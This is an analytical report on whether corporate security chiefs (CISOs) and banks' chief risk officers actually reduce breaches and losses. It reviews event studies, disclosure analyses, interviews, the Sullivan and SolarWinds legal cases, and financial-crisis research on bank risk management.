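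If companies create the post partly to reassure outsiders, they should do so most often when outsiders are alarmed. Some well-known cases fit this pattern. According to Karanja and Rosso, Target spent $148 million on its response and hired its first CISO after intruders took the details of more than 40 million payment cards and the personal data of 70 million customers. The luxury retailer Neiman Marcus also hired its first CISO after losing the details of 350,000 cards. Some of the breached companies that Karanja studied reorganised their security strategy as well as hiring a CISO, and most of the first-time CISOs reported to either the chief executive or the CIO, with no settled preference between the two.

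Karanja and Rosso interpret the press release itself as a signal to the public that the company is committed to changing how it manages security. Of the 55 hires they found, 35 filled newly created posts.

A breach can prompt a company to appoint a security chief, which creates reverse causation in breach studies, but an appointment made for that reason is not necessarily for show. A company that has just lost its customers' data has reason to reassure them and to repair its systems, and it may do both. After its 2009 breach, the payment processor Heartland hired a chief security officer from outside, put that person in the top management team and assigned them its internal risk assessments. The bank J.P. Morgan responded to a breach by pledging to spend $250 million on security. In Hajizada and colleagues' study of ransomware, organisations that had suffered an attack went on to widen their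 protection more than similar ones that had not.

A 2014 PwC survey cited by Karanja and Rosso also provides evidence of the gap that Meyer and Rowan described. Many companies said they had a cybersecurity programme, but the programmes proved inadequate on closer review. Only 28% of the companies had a CISO, so a company can evidently have a policy that exists mostly on paper without having one.

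### How investors respond to an appointment

Meyer and Rowan's argument depends on outsiders rewarding the visible structure. Researchers can check this for listed companies by looking at share prices. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of CISO Appointment Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*, collected announcements of new security chiefs between 2012 and 2019. They dropped those that fell within two days of other important company news, such as earnings, leaving 37 announcements, 28 of them on American markets. They then ran an event study, estimating each company's normal share movements from the 120 trading days beforehand.

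From the day before the announcement to the day after, the shares gained 0.77% more than expected (t = 2.11), with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.5%. Only 22 of the 37 companies gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least that many would gain about one time in six.

Ford and colleagues tried ten time windows, and only this one was significant at the 5% level. If the windows were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant by accident. Because they overlap, the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The researchers describe the price as back to normal by the fourth day. Average returns over longer windows are still positive (0.70% after 20 trading days), but too noisy to be evidence of a lasting gain.

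The gain also came entirely from financial companies. The 17 in the sample gained 1.78% on average, which is significant at the 1% level, while the other 20 companies lost about 0.1%. Banks and insurers face security regulators and depend heavily on customers' trust, so their investors may care more about the news. With groups this small, the difference may also be due to chance.

| Announcement | Number | Average extra return over three days |
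|---|---|---|
| CISO reports to the chief executive | 4 | +1.48% |
| CISO reports to the CIO | 8 | −0.33% |
| Reporting line not given | 16 | +1.07% |
| Company says that the post is new | 8 | −0.13% |
| Announcement implies that the post is new | 4 | +0.15% |
| Not clear whether the post is new | 25 | +1.15% |

Reporting line made no significant difference, though the results leaned in favor of independence from the CIO. Announcements of new CISO posts brought no gain, which counts against the idea that investors reward a company simply for creating a post. Chatterjee and colleagues' study of new CIO posts, which Ford and colleagues used as a model, had found an average gain of 1.16% across 96 announcements. Ford and colleagues suggest that investors expect a company to have a security chief already. If so, the announcement carries both good and bad news, because it reveals that the company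 had none until then.

Even a large and lasting share-price gain would measure how investors responded to the signal, not whether security improved. The new CISO has usually done no work by the day of the announcement. Investors know the person's name and title but not their budget or powers, and in 16 of the 37 cases the announcement did not give the reporting line. A company that intends to change nothing can issue the same press release as one that intends to rebuild its defences, and investors would have to price them alike.

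Ford and colleagues' advice shows how little a share price has to do with security. For the largest share-price gain, they recommend announcing a man who was promoted from within, has a vice-president's title and reports to someone other than the CIO. They also recommend not mentioning whether the post is new. Some of this advice rests on groups of six or seven people. Most of it concerns who the person is and how the company words the news, so a company could follow it without fixing any security weaknesses.

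### What companies write when they have to describe the post

Since the SEC's rule took effect, American listed companies have had to describe their security management every year, whether or not they want to promote it. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of the first descriptions, which averaged 739 words. A language model could shorten the average description by 59% and keep the main points. About one word in twenty was a concrete detail such as a name, a date or a number.

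Neither past attacks nor known weaknesses in a company's IT controls affected the text, so a reader cannot use its quality to identify the companies whose arrangements had already failed. Companies tended to match the length and detail of their competitors' text, as Meyer and Rowan's argument would lead one to expect.

Investors hardly reacted. In 1,204 cases where the annual report did not coincide with earnings news, longer or more specific descriptions were not associated with larger price movements or more trading. In the question sessions of earnings calls at 345 companies, discussion of cybersecurity did not grow significantly more after the rule at the American companies, which it covered, than at the foreign ones. Haapamäki and Sihvonen also looked at companies that had left the section out and had to file it later. Investors did not download these corrections significantly more than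 others, but there were only 11 of them.

None of this proves that the posts described are only for show, since companies may be keeping details from attackers. Investors may also have learned what they needed from the separate reports that companies must file soon after a serious incident. The descriptions do contain new material. Over 40% of their sentences deal with how the company handles risk, and another third with the board's oversight and management's role, subjects that companies had barely covered in their older warnings to investors. Four industry experts the researchers interviewed thought the main benefit was internal, because a company has to write down how it governs security.

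### A post without power, from the inside

Interviews can show what filings leave out. Ashenden and Sasse (2013) interviewed five CISOs whom global organisations had appointed to change how staff behave. According to Karanja and Rosso's summary, the CISOs struggled for credibility because they lacked power, were unsure of their role and could not engage employees effectively.

For *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), Da Silva and Jensen spoke to 15 CISOs and six senior leaders, including chief executives and finance chiefs, at 18 listed companies, mostly multinationals based in Britain. Several CISOs described isolation. One said that colleagues treated him "like a body that needs to be negotiated with", and another said that getting colleagues to engage with security at all had been a hard slog. Some had met anger or reluctance when they brought bad news.

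Da Silva and Jensen compare the CISO to a soothsayer, who interprets signs that nobody else can read. Leaders admitted that they could not judge the subject themselves. One board member said that directors would never have deep expertise and had to trust the CISO while learning what questions to ask. A chief executive spoke of having to decide on the spot whether someone was "bullshitting or not". Meyer and Rowan described this reliance on good faith in place of inspection, although these leaders were at least uneasy about it. Outside standards give some reassurance to directors who cannot check the work themselves. One CISO said his board liked that he had built his work around the US standards institute's framework.

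Da Silva and Jensen argue that CISOs also have an interest in describing the threat as growing and hard to understand, because that makes them hard to replace. One CISO described watching the executive committee's terror during a simulated attack. A frightened board may approve a bigger budget, but it may also feel that it has dealt with the problem by having a CISO.

Da Silva and Jensen think the CISO can also become a totem, an object a group displays to show that it is protected. They note that companies' annual reports name other executives but mention having a CISO without naming the person. They take this to mean that the post matters more to the company's image than the person who holds it. However, the named executives are more senior, and a company might also leave out the CISO's name to avoid telling attackers whom to target.

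Both studies are small, and neither measured how secure the companies were. Da Silva and Jensen found interviewees through professional contacts, and one of them, a practising CISO, did all the interviews. That probably made the CISOs franker, but it also means the evidence comes mostly from people with reason to feel undervalued. Researchers would need to ask the colleagues who ignore CISOs to learn whether the CISOs lack power or use it badly.

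### Signs of a working post

No study has sorted CISO posts into those that work and those that are only for show, then compared breaches between the two groups. The signs below come from studies with other aims, and some are better supported than others.

The job description is the earliest available sign that a post is only for show. Whitten (2008), whose study Karanja and Rosso summarise, interviewed seven security executives and read 33 online advertisements for CISOs. Business strategy got little attention in the interviews or the advertisements, and Whitten concluded that many of the organisations did not understand why a CISO should help to shape it. A CISO whose duties are writing policies, training staff and investigating breaches will hear about a risky new product only after others have approved it. The sample is small and old, but anyone can check whether a new advertisement mentions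 strategy.

The number of known problems should rise after a company appoints a CISO, as Steinbart and colleagues' results on internal audit suggest. One CISO in Da Silva and Jensen's study described the job as "turning over rocks", which makes things appear to get worse. If a company with old systems appoints a CISO and its auditors and directors hear of no new problems in the first year, the most likely explanation is that nobody is looking for them. Outsiders rarely see reports of these problems, so this sign is mostly useful to the board.

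Directors can also look at when they meet the CISO and what they ask of them. One CISO told Da Silva and Jensen that he attended board meetings only when something was going wrong, which leaves no chance to discuss risks before they cause harm. Some leaders expected the CISO to decide whether a risk was acceptable, which is normally up to executives and the board. If a CISO accepts risks without the money to reduce them, everyone else has a reason to stop thinking about them. Da Silva and Jensen recommend having someone else with security expertise at senior level, perhaps a non-executive director, who can challenge the CISO. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that companies with a board risk committee described their security more specifically, while a technology committee made no difference. This is weak support, because a more specific description may only reflect more careful drafting.

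The evidence on breaches suggests that power over other departments matters more than any of these. Liu and colleagues found fewer breaches at universities where a central office made the IT decisions. That study was about IT departments, but a company can also be asked whether its CISO can make a reluctant division replace an insecure system, and whether that has ever happened. If the company cannot give an example, its CISO is probably only an adviser.

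Spending is the easiest sign to misread. New staff and tools after an appointment show that the company was willing to pay for more than a salary, but the hospitals that Angst and colleagues labelled symbolic adopters had also bought security technology. They seem to have lacked the training and changes in routine that make it useful, so a board should ask who uses each new product and what they did about its last warning. Even the substantive adopters had to wait for the benefits, so a company that judges its CISO by the number of breaches after one year could easily mistake an effective post for a symbolic one.

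## What happens when the officer is blamed for a breach?

A CISO who has no power to stop an unsafe project can still lose their job when it leads to a breach. *Beyond the Firewall* (Learmount, 2026) describes this responsibility without authority, drawing on 23 interviews with CISOs, directors, regulators and others. Simon Learmount, who teaches corporate governance at the University of Cambridge, wrote the report in collaboration with ISTARI. CISOs said they attended meetings where decisions were made but were "not a vote", and they often lacked formal authority over budgets. Their companies' tolerance for cyber risk was "implicit, never written down".

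If a sales director insists on launching a product with a known flaw and nobody records who accepted the risk, the CISO can't easily show after a breach that the decision belonged to someone else. Board members may not think it belonged to them either. Learmount cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that more than 80% of boards do not realise they are accountable for cyber risk.

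### Who loses their job

The most direct evidence on dismissals concerns CIOs. Banker and Feng (2019), in *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, found that a CIO was 72% more likely to leave after a breach caused by "system deficiency", but found no such link for breaches caused by criminal fraud or human error.

The study sampled 348 companies from the magazine InformationWeek's annual lists of 500 firms between 2008 and 2016. The researchers counted the highest-ranking IT officer as the CIO and looked for a change of name from one year to the next. They excluded retirements, mergers, promotions and deaths to isolate forced departures. This method could still count a CIO who left for a better job as forced out, and it would miss one whom the board eased into retirement.

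The 72% is a relative increase. If 10 in 100 CIOs lost their jobs in an ordinary year, about 17 in 100 would lose them after such a breach, and most would stay.

The categories are easy to misread. In an article for LSE Business Review, Banker and Feng count attacks by outside hackers as system deficiency, because hackers can succeed when a company has not patched its systems properly. Criminal fraud means theft or misuse of data by employees, contractors or other third parties, as when a MetLife employee with legitimate access sold customers' information. Human error covers cases such as a lost laptop.

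Banker and Feng conclude that boards punish executives for failures in their own area. Chief executives, whose duties are broader, were more likely to leave after breaches caused by system deficiencies or human error, while finance chiefs were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach. The Warwick study found no such effect for chief executives, but it grouped all breaches together, which could hide an effect that only some causes produce.

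This way of assigning blame could be unfair to CISOs. A CIO can usually order staff to install a patch, but a CISO may ask for one and be overruled, and the resulting breach would still count as a system deficiency. It is also unclear whether boards would treat CISOs more harshly than CIOs, because the CISO is closer to the failure but dismissing a better-known executive does more to reassure investors. Banker and Feng warn that a dismissal may be only symbolic if the company then leaves its systems unchanged.

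Dismissing the officer could make another breach more likely. Kwon found more breaches at companies with higher turnover of technology executives, although poor management may cause both. A hospital network's CISO told Learmount that attackers know a change of leadership "resets priorities".

CISOs expect to take the blame. Da Silva (2022), in *Cyber security and the Leviathan*, draws on the same interviews as the study that compared the CISO to a soothsayer. One CISO said it was implicit in the role that "if something goes wrong, you're the guy" who gets fired. Another said he wouldn't escape the spotlight. The interviews ended in July 2020, more than three years before the SEC first sued a CISO, so recent lawsuits did not cause this fear.

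These are expectations, and Da Silva did not count how many CISOs had lost their jobs. Da Silva and Jensen acknowledge that people worried about their position may have been especially willing to take part. The companies' annual reports show that others were also at risk. The reports often described terms that let the company reclaim bonuses, particularly from senior staff, after regulatory investigations or failures in risk management.

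### Two officers in court

Two American cases raised the prospect of legal penalties, a worse outcome for an officer than dismissal. Prosecutors accused Joe Sullivan of Uber of hiding a breach. The SEC accused Tim Brown of SolarWinds of misleading investors about security weaknesses.

Uber suffered a breach in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating its data security. Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and helped lead its response to the FTC. In October 2016, hackers used the same method to steal the names and driver's licence numbers of nearly 600,000 people.

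The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) describes what Sullivan did next. He had staff track down the hackers and press them to sign agreements that presented the attack as research. Uber paid them $100,000, which Sullivan tried to pass off as a reward under its programme for outsiders who report security flaws. He did not tell the FTC about the attack, and he approved false statements to the agency that Uber's stored private data was encrypted. He also told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When the chief executive discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

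A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a known felony. The government had dropped three charges of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, but said that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis".

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the judge should have told the jury to look for a link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The government agreed that the law requires this link but said the jury instructions already covered the requirement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June, so the conviction stands.

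Sullivan was a poor example of an officer blamed for other people's decisions. He was also Uber's deputy general counsel, he approved what it told the FTC, and the jury convicted him for his conduct after the breach. His lawyers argued that he was doing his job.

Brown's case came closer to punishing an officer for poor security. SolarWinds, a software company, was the target of Sunburst, a cyberattack linked to Russia that came to light in 2020. The SEC sued the company and Brown, its CISO, in October 2023. The SEC's amended complaint alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and misleading statements about them, according to *SolarWinds Corporation*, an entry in NYU's database of enforcement cases. Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* (2026) calls the suit the SEC's first to charge a CISO and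 its first to claim that cybersecurity failings broke the rules on accounting controls.

The accounting claim would have made weak security an offence in itself, whatever the company told investors. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains that in July 2024 the court dismissed most of the case, including this claim, and left only narrow fraud claims about certain security disclosures.

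A year later, the parties told the court they had agreed on a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November 2025 they ended the case "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said it had used its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled investors, and the SEC could still sue another CISO on similar grounds.

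### Tenure, insurance and workload

CISOs do not seem to stay long in the job. *Survey Finds Over Half of CISOs Manage 10+ Security Areas* (Gooding, 2025) reports an average tenure of 39 months, based on a Hitch Partners survey of more than 500 security leaders in the United States and Canada. EMA says the more commonly quoted figure is 32 months, but considers the matter more complicated than that number suggests.

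Surveys of CISO tenure reach people who are still in the job. If every CISO stayed six years, a survey would find that they had served three years on average. New posts, which made up most of the hires Karanja and Rosso found, lower the average further because nobody in them can have served long. A short average tenure is therefore weak evidence that companies are dismissing CISOs or that CISOs are burning out.

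Legal protection for CISOs is patchy. Companies can promise to pay an officer's legal costs (indemnification) and can buy directors and officers (D&O) insurance against claims over how their leaders did their jobs. Gooding reports that more than half of CISOs at private companies lack key safeguards of this kind. At public companies, about 22% of CISOs have a personal liability policy, but nearly 29% say they have been in a situation where they considered using one, so some of those who felt the need for a policy did not have one. At private companies, the figures are about 26% and 24%.

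D&O insurance would help an officer in Brown's position more than one in Sullivan's, because policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it. Even so, Sullivan's prosecution changed what CISOs ask for. One told Learmount that this insurance was now part of pay negotiations.

CISOs are also increasingly worried about their own liability. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) found that 78% were concerned about it, and Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* gives the previous year's figure as 56%. Both figures measure concern, so they don't show how many CISOs would turn down a job because of the risk.

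The workload adds to the pressure. One of Learmount's interviewees spent 30% of the week checking lists of components in suppliers' software, and another called the job "part shrink, part diplomat, part technologist". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Growing CISO Role Poses Risks for Companies* (2026), which summarises Learmount's report, says the position has become unsustainable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 23 interviews, though about half of the CISOs in the IANS survey felt much the same.

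### Whether liability strengthens officers or silences them

Personal liability could give a CISO the power to refuse to sign off on poor security. For example, New York requires financial companies to submit a yearly compliance statement signed by both the CISO and the highest-ranking executive. A CISO who could be penalized for a false statement has a reason not to sign, which might give the other executive a reason to fix the problem first.

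Some survey evidence suggests that liability has raised CISOs' standing. Security Magazine's *36% of organizations have outlined roles within cybersecurity teams* (2025) reports that 93% of organisations surveyed by Fastly, a technology company, had changed their policies in the previous year because of concerns about CISOs' liability. One change, made by 41% of organisations, was to give CISOs a larger part in strategic decisions at board level. However, the companies were describing their own policies, and a CISO who takes part in these decisions may still be unable to stop a project.

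The interviews suggest that boards respond more to penalties on the company or its directors. One CISO told Da Silva that boards took notice only when companies such as Marriott and British Airways faced huge fines over personal data. A chief risk officer told Learmount that directors ask whether they will go to jail after the next breach, and that this "focuses minds". Neither example shows that threatening the CISO has the same effect, and it may have less because the people who control the money would not be at risk.

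On the other side, Learmount reports that overload and anxiety about liability are driving people out of the profession, and several leaders described colleagues taking sabbaticals or demanding contractual protection. It is unclear from the interviews how much each cause contributes. Gooding reports that CISOs' cash pay at public companies rose 6.1% in a year, which could mean that candidates wanted compensation for legal risk or that more companies were competing for them.

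The effect on written warnings may matter more, because a board can act only on risks it hears about. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, but it does not measure whether CISOs wrote fewer warnings. Help Net Security says that liability is changing how security leaders handle documentation, which could mean that they write down less or that they record every warning to protect themselves.

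The two court cases give CISOs different incentives. Sullivan's conviction punished concealment, which gives CISOs a reason to report breaches and keep proof that they did. The SEC's case against Brown depended on a gap between SolarWinds' internal weaknesses and its public statements. EMA concludes that internal messages are now potential evidence and that checking public statements about security has become part of the CISO's job. A CISO with enough authority can correct the public statement, but one without it may find it safer not to write the internal warning.

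A company can reduce that temptation by requiring the executive who accepts a risk to sign for it, and by covering any legal costs a CISO incurs for giving honest warnings. It could also promise not to dismiss a CISO for those warnings, much as European law protects data protection officers. These measures would not have helped Sullivan, because he hid a breach from the people he was supposed to tell.

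## Did chief risk officers and similar executives reduce risk?

Chief risk officers (CROs) are the executives most similar to CISOs that researchers have studied in depth, mostly at banks. Bank losses are easier to measure than data breaches because they appear in accounts, reports to regulators and share prices. Researchers can count a breach only if somebody notices and discloses it. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 also hit all banks at once, as American house prices fell and mortgage loans lost value, so researchers can compare how each bank organised its risk management beforehand with how much it lost.

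The detection effect is weaker here but still present. A strict CRO may recognise doubtful loans as bad sooner than a lax one, which raises the recorded total. The crisis was also a single event, so a bank that had avoided mortgages for an unrelated reason will look well managed.

### What a chief risk officer is supposed to do

Banks make money by taking risks, so a CRO who reduced every risk would be doing the job badly. Ellul (2015) explains in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that the board should decide how much risk the bank takes. The CRO's department then measures the risk the whole bank is running and keeps it within the board's limit. This division of responsibility resembles the one between CISOs, who describe a risk, and business leaders, who accept or reject it.

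Banks need this check more than most companies because their depositors and other lenders have less reason to restrain them. Insured depositors don't lose their money if the bank fails, and other lenders may expect the government to rescue a large bank. Traders can also earn bonuses from bets that make a small profit most years and occasionally lose a huge amount. Economists call the danger of such rare, large losses tail risk.

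A chief risk officer (CRO) without power cannot check risk-taking. Ellul gives the example of David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who warned senior managers about the risks of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) but could not restrain those managers.

### Banks with stronger risk management lost less

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether power makes a difference. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings they built a yearly index of the strength of risk management, using six features:

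- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent officer (true in 81% of bank-years)
- whether that officer was an executive (40%)
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives (21%)
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay (31% on average)
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance (31%)
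- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's (44%)

Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, combined the six features into one number, giving most weight to those that tend to occur together. By 2006, 96% of the banks had a CRO, so differences in this number just before the crisis came almost entirely from the CRO's rank and pay and from the board committee.

The table below relates each bank's average index for 2005 and 2006 to its results in 2007 and 2008, after adjusting for size, capital, loan quality and other traits. The last column applies the coefficients to a rise of one standard deviation in the index (0.282 over the whole study).

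| Outcome in 2007 and 2008 | Coefficient (standard error) | Difference for a bank one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average share price fall on the worst 5% of days | −0.029 (0.010) | 0.8 percentage points smaller |
| Annual share return | +0.330 (0.083) | 9.3 percentage points higher |
| Profit as a share of assets | +0.017 (0.005) | 0.5 percentage points higher |
| Bad loans as a share of assets | −0.019 (0.008) | 0.5 percentage points lower |
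| Holdings of the riskier mortgage securities | −3.355 (2.591) | Not significant |
| Derivatives held for trading | +5.246 (3.259) | Not significant |

The first four results are large. JPMorgan Chase had one of the highest indexes (1.178) and Citigroup, which needed a special government rescue, had a low one (0.482). The gap between them corresponds to a difference of about 23 percentage points in annual share return. The fifth result, that banks with a higher index held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, mostly disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for how steeply these holdings rise among the very largest banks.

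Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's index went with a 13% fall in its tail risk the following year, based on comparing each bank with itself over time. The average loss on the worst days would fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Without that comparison, the estimated fall in tail risk was only 5%. High-index banks also had better share returns during the crisis but not in other years, so investors seem to have valued good risk management only during the crisis.

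The pay figures deserve some suspicion. American companies publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in about a fifth of bank-years. For the other bank-years, Ellul and Yerramilli used a figure just below the fifth-highest earner's pay or, if the bank had no CRO, usually the finance chief's pay. So for about four-fifths of the data, the ratio partly measures how far the chief executive's pay exceeds other executives' pay. A low ratio might reflect a domineering chief executive as much as a weak CRO. A bank could well have both, since banks with longer-serving chief executives also had lower indexes.

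### Did the officer cause the difference?

Companies often hire a CISO after a breach, so reverse causation was a concern in studying banks too. Ellul and Yerramilli examined what banks did after 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts and many American banks suffered heavy losses. Risk management became stronger across the industry, but the banks with the worst losses did not strengthen theirs more than the others, and their indexes remained lower for the next decade. Banks therefore do not seem to have responded to losses the way companies respond to breaches.

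If a bank's culture hardly changes even after a disaster, as that result suggests, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their CROs more power, which could make it look as if the CROs reduced risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in culture, but not for a change of attitude that leads a bank to promote its CRO and sell risky assets in the same year.

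The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. The resulting estimates of the effect on tail risk were about 1.7 times the ordinary estimate for the crisis and 2.3 times for the later panel, but both were significant only at the 10% level. These increases are far more believable than those in Gao's instrumented estimates. The instrument still has a weakness because a 1999 law let banks enter new businesses, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways, which could affect their later risk without involving the CRO.

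Another check, which used each bank's own history as a set of instruments, is less reassuring than it appears. It produced a coefficient of −0.097, nearly eleven times the ordinary estimate. The test of the instruments gave a p-value of 1.000, which usually means that there are too many instruments for the test to detect a bad one.

The index also combines measures of the CRO and the board's risk committee. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated them, the CRO's relative pay was mainly associated with higher profits during the crisis. Lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were mainly associated with the committee's experience and activity. Over the longer period, only the CRO's pay was significant across banks, and neither part was significant when they compared each bank with itself over time. The study is good evidence that strong risk management as a whole limits losses,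 but it can't show that the CRO is responsible.

### Whom the chief risk officer reports to, and what lenders paid

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid examined reporting lines at up to 372 American banks. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns in the crisis than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. According to a later review by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and three universities, having a risk committee made no difference in that study.

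This is stronger evidence for independence than any of the work on CISOs' reporting lines, because no survey of whom CISOs report to has measured share returns. But the comparison is between different banks, and a board that asks its CRO to report to it directly is probably already interested in risk. That interest may be what protected the bank. The result fits with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that much of the benefit in the crisis came from active and experienced directors.

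Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied something closer to the officer's daily work, the quality of subprime mortgages. Lenders were selling these loans to investors, which gave them less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Keys and colleagues found that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured a risk manager's power by that person's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and lenders with powerful risk managers had lower default rates. Elsewhere in their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli describe this as a measure of the finance chief's power, so it is unclear whose pay was counted.

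The link between high pay and better loans matches Kwon's finding that companies with better-paid technology executives had fewer breaches. Loan defaults are a much better outcome to study than breaches, because they come to light whether or not the lender has a good risk department. High pay may still be a sign that a lender took lending standards seriously, rather than the reason its loans were better. Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, and they concluded that market forces may have restrained lenders better than regulation did.

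### Banks that appointed officers and bought more derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied 157 of the largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks that appointed a CRO later held more of the new, complex derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks can use them to insure themselves or to gamble.

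Many banks created the post of chief risk officer (CRO) after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), an announcement of a talk by Dobbin, describes how experts hired to handle a new law usually exaggerate the danger of punishment, because that makes them more important. CROs, by contrast, had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit in relation to the risk taken, and they presented themselves as able to satisfy both the law and shareholders. In the American Sociological Association's account of the study, Pernell says that CROs "rebranded themselves" and tried to shrink the financial cushions that banks kept as a margin for error.

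An invented example shows how this could make a bank more fragile. A bank earns $10 million a year on loans that require $100 million of its own capital, a return of 10%. It then pays $2 million a year for derivatives that cover the loans if borrowers default, which lowers the required capital to $40 million. The return rises to 20% ($8 million on $40 million). If the bank uses the other $60 million to support more loans on the same terms, it can lend two and a half times as much and earn $20 million a year. Its measured risk stays the same. But if the company that sold the derivatives cannot pay, the bank has $100 million of capital behind loans that would require $250 million without the derivatives.

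The other proposed mechanism is moral licensing, psychologists' term for people's tendency to behave less carefully after doing something that shows they are responsible. Pernell and colleagues suggest that appointing a CRO made a bank's other managers less careful about risk in this way. A head of trading who used to ask whether a position could sink the bank may leave that question to the CRO, who sees only a summary of thousands of positions.

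Licensing can happen even when everyone acts in good faith and the CRO is excellent. It can also occur alongside symbolic adoption, in which a bank creates the post for show. Such a post may be the most dangerous kind, because it gives colleagues a reason to relax without giving the bank a working check.

The appointments may not have caused the purchases. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger trading operations had stronger risk management, which fits this explanation. The share of their banks with a CRO also rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, during a boom in derivatives, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the appointments from the trend.

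### Can both findings be true?

The two studies compare different things, so their findings may be compatible. Pernell and colleagues examine the effect of appointing a CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli, at least for the crisis, compare banks that nearly all had one and examine how much power the officer and the board committee had. Because of licensing, appointing a CRO could easily increase risk even if giving the officer and committee more power reduces it.

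In a made-up example, a bank's managers stop 60% of dangerous deals, so 40% go ahead. The bank then appoints a CRO, and the managers relax and stop only 30%. The CRO has to stop at least 43% of the remaining deals for the bank to be as safe as before. A CRO who stops 70% of them leaves 21% of the original deals going ahead, about half as many as at the start. One who stops only 20% leaves 56%, so the bank is worse off than with no CRO. The same reasoning applies whenever colleagues relax.

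The studies also measure different outcomes. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the half of banks with stronger risk management held trading derivatives with a face value of 184% of their assets, compared with 28% for the other half. The banks with stronger risk management were also much larger, which explains some of the gap. Both studies broadly find that banks with more developed risk management held more derivatives, but they reach different conclusions about whether this did any harm.

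The face value of a bank's derivatives is a poor measure of how much it could lose. A bank that buys $1 billion of protection against a default and sells $1 billion of the same protection holds $2 billion of derivatives, yet a default costs it almost nothing as long as both partners pay. Tail risk is a better measure because it includes losses from every source. Its weakness is that a dangerous position may not affect the share price until a crisis, so the results for 2007 and 2008 carry the most weight. In those years, banks with strong risk management lost less.

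This makes CROs' training harder to accept as the main explanation. If CROs were pushing banks to take more risk, the banks with the most powerful CROs should have suffered most. Licensing fits these results better, since it predicts the worst outcomes where the post is visible but weak. But much of the protection in the crisis came from the board committee, so the riskiest arrangement may be a CRO whom everyone relies on and no director questions. Neither study compared banks on that basis.

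### When the law requires the post

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Regulators required those with at least $50 billion to also have a CRO who reported to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used these rules as a natural experiment. When the law requires a bank to appoint a CRO, the bank doesn't choose when to do it, so reverse causation is less of a problem.

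The study followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much each bank's share price moved from day to day. It compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks above the same size threshold that had already complied.

The law required 14 banks to create a risk committee, and another 38 already had one. Risk fell by about the same amount in both groups after the law. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with those just below it, which should be alike in most other ways, and again found no significant difference.

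For banks that had to appoint a CRO, the study found an increase in risk of 23% relative to a typical bank, significant at the 1% level. This is weak evidence that CROs increase risk, because only four banks had to appoint one, while 19 already had one. The increase also disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards, which made the other four look worse by comparison. With only four such banks, the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

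The definition of the post matters as much here as it does for CISOs. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only officers with the word "risk" in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit, lending and compliance officers whose responsibilities covered the whole bank. By that definition, every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008, two years before the act passed.

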